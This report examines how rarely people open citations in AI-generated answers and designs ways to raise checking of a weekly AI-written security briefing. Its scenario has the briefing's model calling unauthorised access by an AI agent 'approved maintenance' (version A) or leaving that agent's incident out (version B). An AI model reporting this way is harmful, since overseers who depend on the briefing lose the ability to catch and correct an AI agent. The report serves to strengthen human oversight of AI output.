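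As part of a larger experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded how often participants hovered over citations, which displayed the source's web address. The 303 online participants each asked ChatGPT roughly ten questions of their own, and 197 of them got answers with citations. These 197 hovered over citations in 193 of their 1,976 answers (9.8%), and more than half of them (114) never hovered over any.

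| Study | Who was reading | Action counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Wikipedia readers, 2019 | Click on a reference | 0.29% of page views |
| Chapekis and colleagues | US adults using Google, 2025 | Click on a source in the AI summary | About 1% of visits to pages with a summary |
| Haddad and colleagues | Users of Asta's report tool, 2025 | Click through to a paper | 3.8% to 5.5% of reports |
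| Ding and colleagues | Online participants, 2024 | Hover over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Students judging accuracy, 2025 | Click on a reference in ChatGPT | About 12% |

The rates rise as people have more reason to look, but the trend is weaker than it appears in the table, because the 9.8% figure counts glances at a web address, which take much less effort than opening a page.

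### What people say they do

Surveys, which rely on people's own accounts, suggest more frequent checking. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. About 95% said they verified its answers some of the time, 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot provided.

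Much of the gap between 95% and 1% arises because the survey figure is a share of people and the Google figure is a share of visits. Someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say that they check sometimes.

A rough calculation suggests that this doesn't explain everything. In Pew's month of data, 58% of the 900 adults made at least one search that produced an AI summary, and those people made 12,593 such searches, or about 24 each. If each person clicked on a source in 1% of them, the chance of clicking at least once in the month would be 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. Nearly four in five people would open no sources all month. The real share is probably higher, because a few frequent clickers account for many of the clicks.

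The survey was about chatbots, and people may check a chatbot's answers more often than a Google summary they didn't ask for. They may also verify an answer by searching again, which Pew's figure doesn't include. But some of the 95% probably reported what they think they ought to do. If the company wants to know whether the executive checks the briefing, it will learn more from a log than from a questionnaire.

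### Why the executive's rate could be higher or lower

Readers have more reason to check a summary when an important decision depends on it, as when an executive may have to shut down an AI agent. Google searches seldom lead to such decisions. Someone who looks up an actor's age loses little if the summary is wrong, and so has little reason to open the source. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% of people said that important or high-stakes subjects led them to double-check.

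Other differences make checking less likely. The executive may assume that the security staff have already read the page. The briefing also arrives every week in the same format. If it is accurate for six months, every link the executive opens in that time will confirm the text, and the habit of opening links will probably have faded by the time a false sentence appears. The executive can also check without clicking, for example by phoning the head of security.

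The number of links matters too. Suppose the executive opens one of the briefing's 20 citations at random each week. If we count the way Pew counts Google visits, this reader checks 100% of the time. But the chance of opening the citation behind the false sentence is only 5%. With the other values from the earlier calculation, the chance of catching the error is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 2.5%. The company should count openings per citation and look separately at the sentences that affect a decision.

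### Citations that nobody opens still raise trust

Links also affect readers who never use them. Ding and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search had found for the answer, and others got random pages from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

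Participants trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without them. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Because participants were randomly assigned to see citations or not, this is good evidence that the citations themselves raised trust.

In the briefing, the link would make the false sentence about "approved maintenance" more credible even if the executive never opened it. This could cancel out the link's benefit. The link is worth having only if it prompts more checks than it discourages. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a citation the executive would have doubted the sentence and phoned someone 10% of the time. With a citation, the executive opens it and catches the error 6% of the time, but phones only 4% of the time because the sentence looks well supported. The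 total is still about 10%. No experiment has measured this trade-off for a briefing.

Ding and colleagues also found that participants gave lower trust ratings when they had checked the citations. This result is harder to interpret, because participants decided for themselves whether to check. There are at least three explanations:

- Doubt may lead to checking. Ding and colleagues expected this, since they define trust partly as a willingness not to monitor someone.
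- Checking may lead to doubt. A participant who hovered over a random citation would have seen an address that had nothing to do with the question.
- Something else may cause both. A sceptical person may check more and also give lower ratings, whatever the citations contain.

The analysis adjusted for participants' age, politics and other characteristics, and for whether the citations were random. That makes some versions of the third explanation less likely, but it can't show whether participants' doubt came before or after the check. Answers with random citations that participants had checked scored an average of 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing a bad source may have removed the extra trust, or participants may have checked the answers they already distrusted.

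An experiment could show whether checking lowers trust by randomly choosing who has to check. If checking exposes bad sources, trust should fall for answers with random citations and stay the same for answers with relevant ones. The study therefore gives no reason to fear that an executive who checks more will trust accurate briefings less. It also doesn't show that checking would lower trust in wrong answers specifically, because the researchers didn't record whether the answers were correct.

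### Four ways to show the same sources

If few people open sources, one remedy is to make the sources easier to see. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested this with 372 people, who used a chatbot to research and write a short essay on a policy question such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. Everyone's chatbot cited sources with small badges in the text. The layouts differed in where the details of each source appeared:

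- in a list that stayed folded until the reader opened it
- on a card that appeared when the reader hovered over a badge
- on cards at the end of each answer
- on cards in a sidebar, next to the sentences that cited them.

The table shows averages per person. The third row is the second divided by the first.

| | Folded list | Hover card | End of answer | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations shown by the chatbot | 26.5 | 26.4 | 25.7 | 26.9 |
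| Times the person opened a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Openings per 100 citations shown | 17 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Total time reading opened sources | 69 seconds | 23 seconds | 41 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Hovers over badges and cards | 24 | 23 | 36 | 41 |
| Citations in the finished essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

People opened the most sources in the layout that hid them the most, probably because clicking a badge was an easy way to find out what the source was. The other layouts showed a title and a short extract without a click. Opening more sources therefore doesn't prove that people checked more. Hover counts don't prove it either, because the pointer can cross a sidebar card by accident or when someone goes to drag the card into the essay.

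Layout made no significant difference to people's trust in the chatbot, how transparent they found it or how confident they felt. He and Liu conclude that designers can safely add some friction. That may be too optimistic for a weekly briefing, because their participants were paid to complete one session of about 23 minutes, while an executive can stop reading a tiresome page.

The sidebar seemed to help people who had many sources. An AI model scored the essays for critical thinking, and as the number of citations grew, the sidebar group's scores improved relative to the folded-list group's. With few citations, the sidebar group scored worse. The published coefficients put the crossover at about 18 citations, or anywhere from 14 to 24 allowing for rounding. A briefing with 20 citations falls within that range, so the study gives little reason to prefer one layout over the other for it. The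 study also included no planted errors, so it can't show which layout helps people catch errors.

The task's rules inflated all these figures. Everyone had to watch a video on how to use the sources, exchange at least four messages with the chatbot and cite at least four different sources. Without such rules, He and Liu would not have had enough behaviour to compare, and the comparison between layouts is still fair because the rules were the same for everyone. But the figure of 17 openings per 100 citations doesn't predict how often people would open sources they were free to ignore.

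People also cited sources without opening them. Those with hover cards cited at least four sources each and opened an average of 1.2, so they opened at most about a third of the sources they cited. Most of them apparently relied on the extract on the card.

If most readers only glance at the preview, the briefing's designers should make sure it shows the evidence needed to judge the claim. For the sentence about approved maintenance, the card could show the twelve blank approval fields, so the executive would see the error without clicking.

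### Making the reader judge first

A stronger measure is to make readers think before they can accept the AI's output. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and the rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In AI tools, the step may be a delay, a question about what could be wrong, or a request for the user's own answer before the AI's answer appears.

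In a 2021 paper that He and Liu cite, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing steps can reduce overreliance. But according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, the steps that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. That is a serious drawback for a weekly briefing, since an executive can have the step removed.

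Forcing steps don't always work. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which they may have worsened automation bias, the tendency to defer to the machine. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them.

A gentler way to encourage checking is to show the evidence before the conclusion. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for food scientists that answers questions from a database of facts about foods, chemicals and diseases. The tool shows users what it retrieved before it reveals the answer. Six people with food-science experience tried it, and the researchers saw them inspect the evidence before seeing the answer and trace discrepancies back to their origin. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that they caught more errors than they would have with an ordinary chatbot.

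Lee and colleagues also conclude that users of the tool can't verify information that is missing both from what it retrieves and from their own knowledge. When someone asked an earlier prototype why spinach is good for gout, it looked up gout but failed to recognise spinach as something to search for. The user could discover this only by noticing that a table had no row for spinach. This limit matters for version B, because an executive who has never heard of the AI agent wouldn't know to check whether it was missing.

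Before revealing version A's sentence about approved maintenance, the page could show the blank approval fields and ask whether anyone had approved the access. At a minute per question, asking about all 20 sentences would take 20 minutes a week, which few executives would tolerate for long. Asking only about sentences that describe an incident as approved, harmless or resolved would be more realistic. A program could find these with a list of words, so the model that wrote the briefing wouldn't select which sentences get a question.

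For version B, the executive would have to make the judgement before seeing the briefing. The page could first list the titles of the 120 records that staff flagged, and the executive would mark the five that seem most important. At ten seconds per title, this would also take 20 minutes. An executive who marked a record about the AI agent would then notice that the briefing never mentions it. None of these studies tested this design, and it would fail if the titles were as bland as "system maintenance".

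### Warnings on doubtful passages

Warnings take less of the reader's time than forcing steps because they direct attention to a few sentences. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, people said that a sign of low confidence would help them decide how much research to do themselves. One suggested that the chatbot show doubtful parts in bold, with a request to fact-check them.

The same paper cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages did reduce overreliance, but also made people reject more correct answers. That is probably a good tradeoff for a security briefing, because resolving a needless doubt takes only a phone call.

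Passages without a warning may also get less scrutiny. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the AI had double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, or the share of the answer that came from the source. Some switched between meanings during the interview.

In a later experiment by the same researchers, 5,151 US adults each saw one example of a chatbot's answer, some with a confidence rating, source labels or both. These additions slightly changed how people rated the chatbot, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured opinions rather than checking, so a warning might still get someone to open a source.

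False alarms are the main long-term drawback of warnings. Suppose a system flags 80% of false sentences and 10% of true ones, and that one weekly briefing in four contains a false sentence. The system would flag about two true sentences a week but only one false sentence every five weeks, so about 91% of its warnings would be false alarms. An executive who checked the first ten warnings would probably find nothing wrong in nine cases, and might well ignore the next one.

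If, without that fatigue, the executive opened a marked citation half the time and an unmarked one 12% of the time, the chance of opening the citation behind the false sentence would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 42%. The warnings would then raise the chance of catching the error from 6% to about 21%.

But both calculations assume a detector that recognises 80% of false sentences. A model that mistakes the twelve incidents for approved maintenance may give that reading a high confidence rating, and a detector that relies on the rating would then miss the error. A fixed rule, like the one suggested for omissions, would be more dependable here. A program could mark any sentence that contains "approved" if the form names no approver, and such warnings would be rare and nearly always worth following up.

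### Checking quotas

The company could require the executive to open, say, five of 20 citations each week, chosen at random by the software. This would raise the chance of opening the citation behind the false sentence from 12% to 25%, and the chance of catching the error from 6% to 12.6% (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.9). But if haste halved the chance of noticing the problem, the chance of catching the error would be 6.3%, almost the same as before, even though the executive would be opening twice as many links.

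He and Liu required participants in their experiment to send at least four messages and cite at least four sources in an essay. After the fourth message, 61% stopped. The average essay had between five and six citations, many of them to sources the writer hadn't opened. These participants had no reason to do more than the task demanded, whereas an executive might. But if an interface requires a set number of clicks, readers will probably make them, and the log will look reassuring whether or not anyone has read the records.

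The software could instead prompt readers for something that only the record contains, such as the name of the person who approved the access. In version A, a reader looking for that name would find the error. This combines a quota with a forced judgement, so it brings the delay and annoyance of both.

The software should also choose the citations, because an executive in a hurry would pick the shortest records. A purely random choice wastes effort on sentences that would matter little if they were wrong. The security team could reserve three of the five places for sentences that say an incident needs no action, and draw the other two at random. In version B, a citation quota of any size achieves nothing.

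### Errors planted to keep readers alert

People tend to stop looking for things they almost never find. If one weekly briefing in four contains a false sentence and the executive opens five of the 20 citations in each at random, they will open the citation behind a false sentence about once every 16 weeks. Even a conscientious reader might stop checking before then.

Airport screeners have the same problem, since they look at thousands of bags for each one that contains a weapon. Screening software therefore sometimes adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray and then shows the screener whether they caught it. The security team could do something similar with the briefing by changing one true sentence each week and revealing the change after the executive has finished reading. An executive who opened five citations would come across a planted error about once every four weeks.

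Planting errors also lets the company measure how often this executive catches errors in this briefing. The other studies in this area offer only indirect evidence of that. A useful estimate would take time. If the executive caught five of 20 planted errors over 20 weeks, the observed catch rate would be 25%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Even so, the company would know that it can't rely on the executive to find most errors.

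The result is meaningful only if the planted errors resemble real ones. An executive who was merely paying attention would notice a briefing that reported 4,000 stolen laptops. Changing "IT hasn't confirmed that the disk is encrypted" to "the disk is encrypted" would be a fairer test, because models make that kind of mistake.

The team also needs to know exactly which errors it has planted. Lee and colleagues put errors into the prototype that preceded VArify, for example by reversing the meaning of positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. Because the software generated its answers live and made some of the changes at random, the number of visible errors varied, and planted errors could appear alongside the software's real failures. That was acceptable for a study of where five users got stuck, but it would make a catch rate impossible to calculate. For the briefing, someone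 should write each false sentence by hand and confirm that the original was true.

The obvious drawback is that the company deliberately gives its executive false information. At the catch rate of about 6% assumed for version A, more than nine in ten planted errors would go unnoticed until the reveal. Before then, the executive might forward the page or mention the false statement in a meeting. The team should avoid planting anything that calls for immediate action, block forwarding until the reveal, and correct the page before anyone files it. Executives should also know about the practice and agree to it. Some may then assume that every surprising sentence is a test, which would be dangerous when one is true.

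For version B, the team could test whether the executive reads the list of flagged records that the briefing doesn't cover. They would remove a sentence about a flagged incident from the briefing, so that the incident should appear on the list, and see whether the executive asks about it. The team should choose a minor incident that staff have already dealt with, so that nothing urgent goes unreported during the test.
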